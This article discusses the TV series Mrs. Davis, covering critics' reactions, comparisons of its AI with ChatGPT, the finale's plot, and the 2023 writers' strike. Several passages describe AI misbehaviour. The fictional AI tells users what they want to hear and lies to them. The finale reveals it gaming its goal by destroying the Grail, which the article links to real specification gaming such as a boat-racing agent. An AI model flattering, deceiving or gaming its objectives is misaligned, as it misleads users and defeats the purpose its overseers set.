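Several critics doubted that the show had much to say about technology. TheWrap thought setting AI against religion only highlighted "how little the show really says" about people's dependence on devices. Its reviewer complained that both forces come and go as the plot requires, making it hard to believe that either is urgent. Rowles, who wrote after the first four episodes, found the debate between faith and technology superficial but enjoyed the show anyway. The Spool thought the show needed depth that it never achieved. Even Woo, who loved it, felt that its themes didn't fully come together.

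TechRadar's *In Mrs. Davis, AI is almost identical to magic* called the series "uneven", with slow stretches and possibly too many ideas. Its reviewer, Lance Ulanoff, had watched all eight episodes and was only 60% sure he had understood them. He also kept waiting to learn about the people responsible for the AI. That was a natural interest for a technology journalist in April 2023, when much of the news about chatbots was about competition between Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The show's AI has no company competing for users, so the series barely covers that competition.

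Maciak was enthusiastic about the show, but he thought its originality lay in the storytelling and said that its vision of AI was "not a particularly new" one. Mrs. Davis has the benefits that technology's admirers usually promise and the risks that its critics usually fear. The show could therefore look prophetic in 2023 partly because it repeated what people had been saying about AI for years.

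Clayton Purdom was almost alone in finding the show's idea of AI new. In Primetimer's *Peacock's Mrs. Davis Tries to Zany Up Our Boring Dystopia*, he wrote that the show's most novel suggestion was that AI "will suck", because it will be boring and clichéd, and that it will coddle people. He linked this to "boring dystopia", the late critic Mark Fisher's phrase for a world of conveniences that leave people vaguely isolated and uneasy. But Purdom doubted that the idea made for good television, and asked whether any of the plot matters if every turn is a knowing cliché.

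His point about clichés is one of the better comparisons with ChatGPT. A language model predicts what text is likely to come next, so it tends to fall back on familiar phrases and plots unless a user steers it elsewhere. Purdom had tried ChatGPT and could imagine a better model producing formulaic scripts. Similarly, Mrs. Davis, the show's AI, chooses the Holy Grail because it appears in so many of the stories she has learned from.

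### The fictional AI and ChatGPT as it was

ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*, and Mrs. Davis, the AI in the show, has forty times as many. The way people used them differed even more. Mrs. Davis talks in its users' ears all day, while people typed questions to ChatGPT on a website. OpenAI didn't release a phone app for it until 18 May 2023, the day of the show's finale. TechRadar was right that people used such chatbots for an occasional question or a report for work, but it exaggerated in saying that only a handful of people used them.

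The comparison with ChatGPT is weakest on initiative. Mrs. Davis decides what its users should do, and it pursues Simone when she won't listen. FilmHounds described this as a role reversal, with people carrying out tasks for an AI. ChatGPT only responded to prompts. It would plan a person's week if asked, but it couldn't contact anyone first, and it had no plans for people who had never used it. Merchant had good reason to call the AI "more TikTok than SkyNet", because social media was much closer to the show in this respect. Its apps send notifications and choose what people see next.

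The AI in Mrs. Davis only partly resembles ChatGPT in how it adapts to each user. Reactor describes a widower who longs to hear his late wife's piano. The AI fills a field with pianos so that he can find the right one himself, which satisfies him and lets him feel that he has completed a quest. In April 2023, ChatGPT could adjust its tone and advice within a conversation, but it kept no memory of earlier ones, so the widower would have had to tell it about the piano again each time.

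ChatGPT was somewhat like Mrs. Davis in trying to please its users. The AI in the show admits that its users are "much more responsive when I tell them exactly what they want to hear". OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and such training can reward agreement and confidence as well as accuracy. False statements from Mrs. Davis and ChatGPT could look similar, but they had different causes. When Mrs. Davis lies to Simone's mother, it is deliberately hiding the truth. Most of ChatGPT's false statements were errors, and it made them just as fluently when they weren't what anyone wanted to hear.

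The strongest parallel is that people treat a program as a person. Merchant thought much of the chatbots' power came from convincing users that they had a relatable personality and endless knowledge, and that companies would use this to sell things. Maciak mentioned Roose, and a Google employee who insisted the company's AI had a soul. He wondered whether films like *Her* had primed such people, and whether the chatbots talked that way because they had learned from the same stories. Neither of his examples involved ChatGPT, so they support a comparison with chatbots in general more than with ChatGPT.

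People also find it hard to stop personifying the app, even when they have noticed the habit. Johnston praised the series for not personifying the app "the way everyone else does", but earlier in the same review used "herself" for the app, writing that Mrs. Davis will "shut herself off forever" if Simone finds the Grail.

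## The finale, the writers' strike and viewers' responses, May 2023 to 2026

Peacock released the last episode on 18 May 2023, sixteen days after Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike. The episode uses a joke about chicken wings to explain where Mrs. Davis, the show's AI, came from and why it wants the Holy Grail. Some critics took the joke as a sign that the show had never really been about AI. Others, with the strike in mind, cited the series as proof that studios could not do without writers.

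### How the AI went wrong

In the finale, Simone tracks down Joy, the programmer who wrote the original code. In 2013, Joy had pitched an app to the restaurant chain Buffalo Wild Wings that would reward people for helping each other. Vulture's *Should We Be Scared of Buffalo Wild Wings?* recounts that the company rejected the app because it only wanted one that sold chicken. Joy removed the company's name and put the code online for anyone to use or alter. Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Ending Explained* assumes that other programmers then changed it before it reached everyone's phones.

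Joy had also put the first page of the staff handbook in the code, where it remained. The handbook's first rule is that "100% customer satisfaction is our Holy Grail". The program took this figure of speech literally and equated total satisfaction with the actual Grail. It could not satisfy everyone, so it set out to have the Grail destroyed. Joy's guess is that the program would no longer be failing to reach the Grail if the Grail did not exist. Johnston's *Mrs. Davis Perfected the Mystery Box Show* quotes her saying that the code is "gaming for that" by removing the cup.

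The AI in Mrs. Davis takes a company's phrase "holy grail" literally, then tries to get rid of the thing it was told to pursue. The second mistake is much more realistic than the first. Real programs sometimes meet a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Getting rid of a goal is a more extreme version of the same fault. But ChatGPT could easily have explained what a company means by its "holy grail". Taking the phrase literally is more typical of the older, sillier programs in Janelle Shane's book.

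The handbook also explains much of the AI's reward system. Connolly reports in *How the Mrs. Davis Finale Got Its Wings* that the writers went through the real handbook for details and hid several in earlier episodes. The wings were originally chicken wings, and the expiration dates came from coupons. Hernandez and Lindelof wanted to include blue cheese but thought it would give the answer away.

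The expiration dates are a ruse. Wiley reports to a building in the desert, where he boards a roller coaster that his handler insists will kill him. Den of Geek traces the ride to the Euthanasia Coaster, a hypothetical design from 2010 by Julijonas Urbonas, then a doctoral student in London. Wiley survives and finds that he wants to live. The AI meant well, but letting him believe he would die on a fixed day was a far crueller lie than the one it told Simone's mother.

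Simone destroys the Grail by drinking from it, and the AI keeps its promise to shut down. By then she knows that it has been trying to help people, but she goes ahead because it knows how to satisfy them but not how to care for them. In their last conversation, with Simone's mother as the proxy, the AI asks whether a mother's purpose is to protect her child from pain. Simone answers that nobody can avoid pain, and that a mother's job is to help when it comes. After the shutdown, users around the world don't know what to do, and the first minutes include a car crash and a shopping cart abandoned in a car park.

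### Why the AI came from a restaurant

Lindelof told Connolly that people credit technology with frightening powers, but that algorithms are "always generated by corporations in order to sell us something". He therefore thought the AI's origin should be silly and involve selling something. Hernandez similarly said in SYFY WIRE's *The Buffalo Wild Wings Connection Explained in Mrs. Davis* that she found it funny for the wizard behind the curtain to be a company.

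She also said that the chain was not product placement and that the writers had used its name as a placeholder, expecting the company to refuse. SYFY WIRE and Peacock had the same owner, but the chain's account is consistent with hers. Its marketing chief told Vulture that Lindelof had called to say the show would work only with the company's agreement, and that Warner Bros. had sent all the scripts before filming. The joke still worked well as advertising, and after the finale Peacock was giving away the chain's gift cards, while the chain's website had a poster for the show beside an offer of cheap wings.

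The plot only partly supports Lindelof's point about corporations. The company rejected Joy's app because it did more than sell chicken, and the AI took over the world after Joy gave the code away. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar had spent the series waiting to learn who was responsible for the AI, and it turned out to be Joy, a well-meaning programmer who had long since lost control of it. The closest parallel in that spring's news was LLaMA, a language model whose files leaked online in March 2023 after Meta had shared them with researchers.

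### Critics who thought the show was not about AI

Kathryn VanArendonk's Vulture essay, *Mrs. Davis Wasn't Really About AI After All*, made the fullest case for the claim in its title. She thought the excitement over ChatGPT wasn't about AI either. She saw both ChatGPT and the show's app as funhouse mirrors that reassembled things people had already made and showed people their own desires. She considered a bleaker reading, in which AI is a tool companies use to watch and manipulate their customers, but thought the show went beyond it. Wiley and the Mother Superior find real meaning through the app, despite its origin in a restaurant. For VanArendonk, the series was ultimately about Simone's distinction between satisfying people and caring about them, which a customer may not notice.

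This account of the ending is persuasive, but the distinction also describes a real problem with chatbots like ChatGPT, whose answers could please people without helping them. VanArendonk was right that the show is not much concerned with machine consciousness or how AI works. Russell had reached much the same conclusion through a religious reading of the show.

Johnston drew a more reassuring lesson, that AI "isn't the looming threat people think it is", because an AI is only code and code is fallible. The plot suggests the opposite, since Mrs. Davis misreads a staff handbook and a nun ends up inside a whale. A program doesn't have to be clever to do harm if half the world obeys it. Betty Gilpin was more careful, telling Connolly that the AI was "just a robot puppy" that wanted to make people happy, and that this showed more about people than about AI.

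Sean T. Collins, who reviewed the series for Vulture, liked Joy's remark that algorithms are "super dumb". In a post about his review, *"Mrs. Davis" thoughts, Season One, Episode Eight*, he called AI programs "moronic" and said they plagiarised Wikipedia and drew people with 17 fingers. He thought 2023 needed this attitude because business leaders were presenting AI as a replacement for almost everything people do. But he complained that the show's valuable insights "kind of begin and end there".

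### The writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike on 2 May, with three episodes of *Mrs. Davis* still to come. The guild was mainly seeking better pay, but *A.I. is one of the main reasons* (Coyle, 2023) reported for the Associated Press that fear of chatbots writing or rewriting scripts was among the leading causes. *Can AI ever fully replicate creative writing?* (Kelly) quoted the guild's demands that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that they not train AI on work done under the guild's contract.

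The demand on source material was largely about pay. Writers feared that studios would have a chatbot produce a rough draft and then hire a writer at a lower rate to fix it. The studios' negotiators responded by offering an annual meeting about the technology.

Critics quickly used the show to support the writers. In *"Mrs. Davis" thoughts, Season One, Episode Seven*, Collins pretended to have received a message from a secret resistance group called the WGA. The message reminded readers that Jason Ning and Jonny Sun had written the episode and that writers deserved fair pay. Sun's inclusion was slightly awkward because he had also built the title generator.

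Rowles (2023) made the argument at greater length in *The Joyfully Bonkers 'Mrs. Davis' Finale Is the Anti-Algorithm*, published by Pajiba the day after the finale. He called the series some of the best proof imaginable that AI should never replace writers, because only brilliantly creative people could have thought of it. He also described the plot to ChatGPT, which replied that the idea could make an "engaging and unique story" but would need careful storytelling and well-developed characters. Rowles said Hernandez and Lindelof had provided exactly that.

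ChatGPT's reply would suit almost any complicated plot, and Rowles had asked it to judge a story, not to write one. The title generator is a bigger problem for him, as it was for Maciak, because a program had produced some of the show's strangest material. A student reviewer at the Daily Utah Chronicle noticed the problem in June. The reviewer compared the plot to the random AI-generated stories that circulate online and mentioned the titles, but still concluded that machines will never replicate such storytelling, because people had shaped the apparent randomness on purpose. This argument is better than Rowles's because the hard part was fitting a whale, a sneaker commercial and a dead magician into one story.

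This argument applies only to unusual shows like *Mrs. Davis* and would give little help to a writer on a routine crime drama. At a television festival in June, Kelly heard people question whether every production was aiming for good writing, since a show that feels machine-made can still attract a large audience. The writers at the festival also disagreed about how far AI would go. Javier Grillo-Marxuach predicted that it would write *Succession*, while Alena Smith, who created *Dickinson*, expected a lasting difference between what people and robots could make.

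Hernandez and Lindelof gave Connolly their interview about the finale in April, before the strike, so their comments weren't a response to it. The "anti-algorithm" reading came from critics. Lindelof himself had been open to using ChatGPT for ideas in a writers' room.

The strike lasted 148 days and won what Coyle called "significant guardrails" on AI. Under the new contract, writers could use generative AI with the studio's consent, but studios could not require it. According to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, a writer who started from an AI-generated script would receive full pay and credit. The guild did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts, but it reserved the right to challenge the practice. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) also notes that the contract failed to cover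 AI material that had already been published. These terms would probably have allowed Sun's title generator if the studio had agreed to it.

### What viewers thought

There is very little evidence about ordinary viewers. Variety's *'Ponies' Canceled at Peacock After One Season*, a 2026 article about another series, noted that Peacock doesn't regularly release ratings, and Den of Geek described the viewing figures for *Mrs. Davis* as unknown. At the end of October 2026, 80% of the audience ratings on Rotten Tomatoes, which came from only a few hundred people, were favourable, compared with 92% of the critics' reviews. Prime Video lists a score of 7.3 out of 10 from the film and television database IMDb. Most people who chose to rate the show liked it, but these scores don't show how many people watched it or gave up after an episode.

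Six viewers' comments on Rotten Tomatoes from June to October 2026 are mostly about the absurd plot, the acting and whether the story comes together. None mentions AI. Six comments could easily be unrepresentative, but they suggest that people could watch the show without thinking about ChatGPT.

The fan reviews are equally few. Damn Fine Cup's *What Would the Algorithm Do?* (2023) calls the show a goofy and possibly troubled sibling of the comic novel *Good Omens*, and describes its AI as only "supposedly" maternal and caring. Doux Reviews (2023) calls Simone's mother so calculating that "she might as well be an algorithm", and admits failing to persuade someone else to try the series. FilmHounds' *Mrs Davis and the age of AI* says the show makes its viewers optimistic, but this seems to be the writer's own reaction.

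Four days after the finale, a source at Peacock told TVLine that there were no plans for a second season. This is poor evidence that the show failed, because Peacock had already moved it into the Emmy category for limited series, and in March Hernandez had told Den of Geek that she approached it as "a really tight, single season of television". A huge audience might still have persuaded Peacock to order another season.

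The only Emmy nomination for *Mrs. Davis* was for the sound editing of the first episode. The Television Critics Association nominated the series for two awards and Gilpin for another, but neither won. Critics had been the show's strongest supporters from the start, so their nominations add little evidence of its wider popularity.

### Later releases and reassessments

The series became available to British viewers on ITVX on 28 November 2024, according to What to Watch, two days before the second anniversary of ChatGPT's release. TV & Satellite Week introduced it as "weird and wonderful" and mentioned Lindelof's earlier hits. In August 2026, Deshler (2026) put a picture of Gilpin in her habit above the introduction to *10 Underrated TV Shows Streaming On Peacock*, where he told readers they had probably not heard of many of the shows. The series seems to have become a minor favourite that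 people recommend to each other, and scholars seem to have written little about it.

Hernandez and Lindelof seem to have said little publicly about the show's view of AI since 2023. When Lindelof promoted his superhero series *Lanterns* in August 2026, *'Lanterns' Won't Go on Too Long Like 'Lost' Did* (Eddy, 2026) listed *Mrs. Davis* among his acclaimed shows but reported a question about *Lost*. *'Lanterns' Head Damon Lindelof Wants Adaptation Fans to Chill* (Carter, 2026) covered his views on adapting other people's work.

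### The claims of 2023 and the AI of 2026

Lindelof's remark that AI is "really stupid" is no longer true. Rivka Galchen's *The Year Math Changed Forever*, a New Yorker article of November 2026 that Longreads recommended, describes AI solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The programs could not have copied answers that nobody had found, so machines can make something original. Rowles and the student reviewer were talking about stories, and the mathematical results don't settle whether the same is true of those, because a computer can check a proof but people have to decide whether a comedy is good. Mrs. Davis's real trouble was pursuing the wrong goal, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that a program will pursue the right one.

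The show's treatment of dependence has aged better. Looking back after about three years of chatbots, the blogger K. Vibber thought the important question was where using technology ends and "offloading our thinking to it" begins. Vibber compared the AI's users to drivers who follow Google Maps to a collapsed bridge. In 2023, Lindelof had heard parents worry about screens. Jessica Lucas's *No iPad Till After Dinner, Mom*, an October 2026 New York magazine article, is about older people who spend more time than ever on feeds full of low-quality AI material, and whose adult children have to rescue them.
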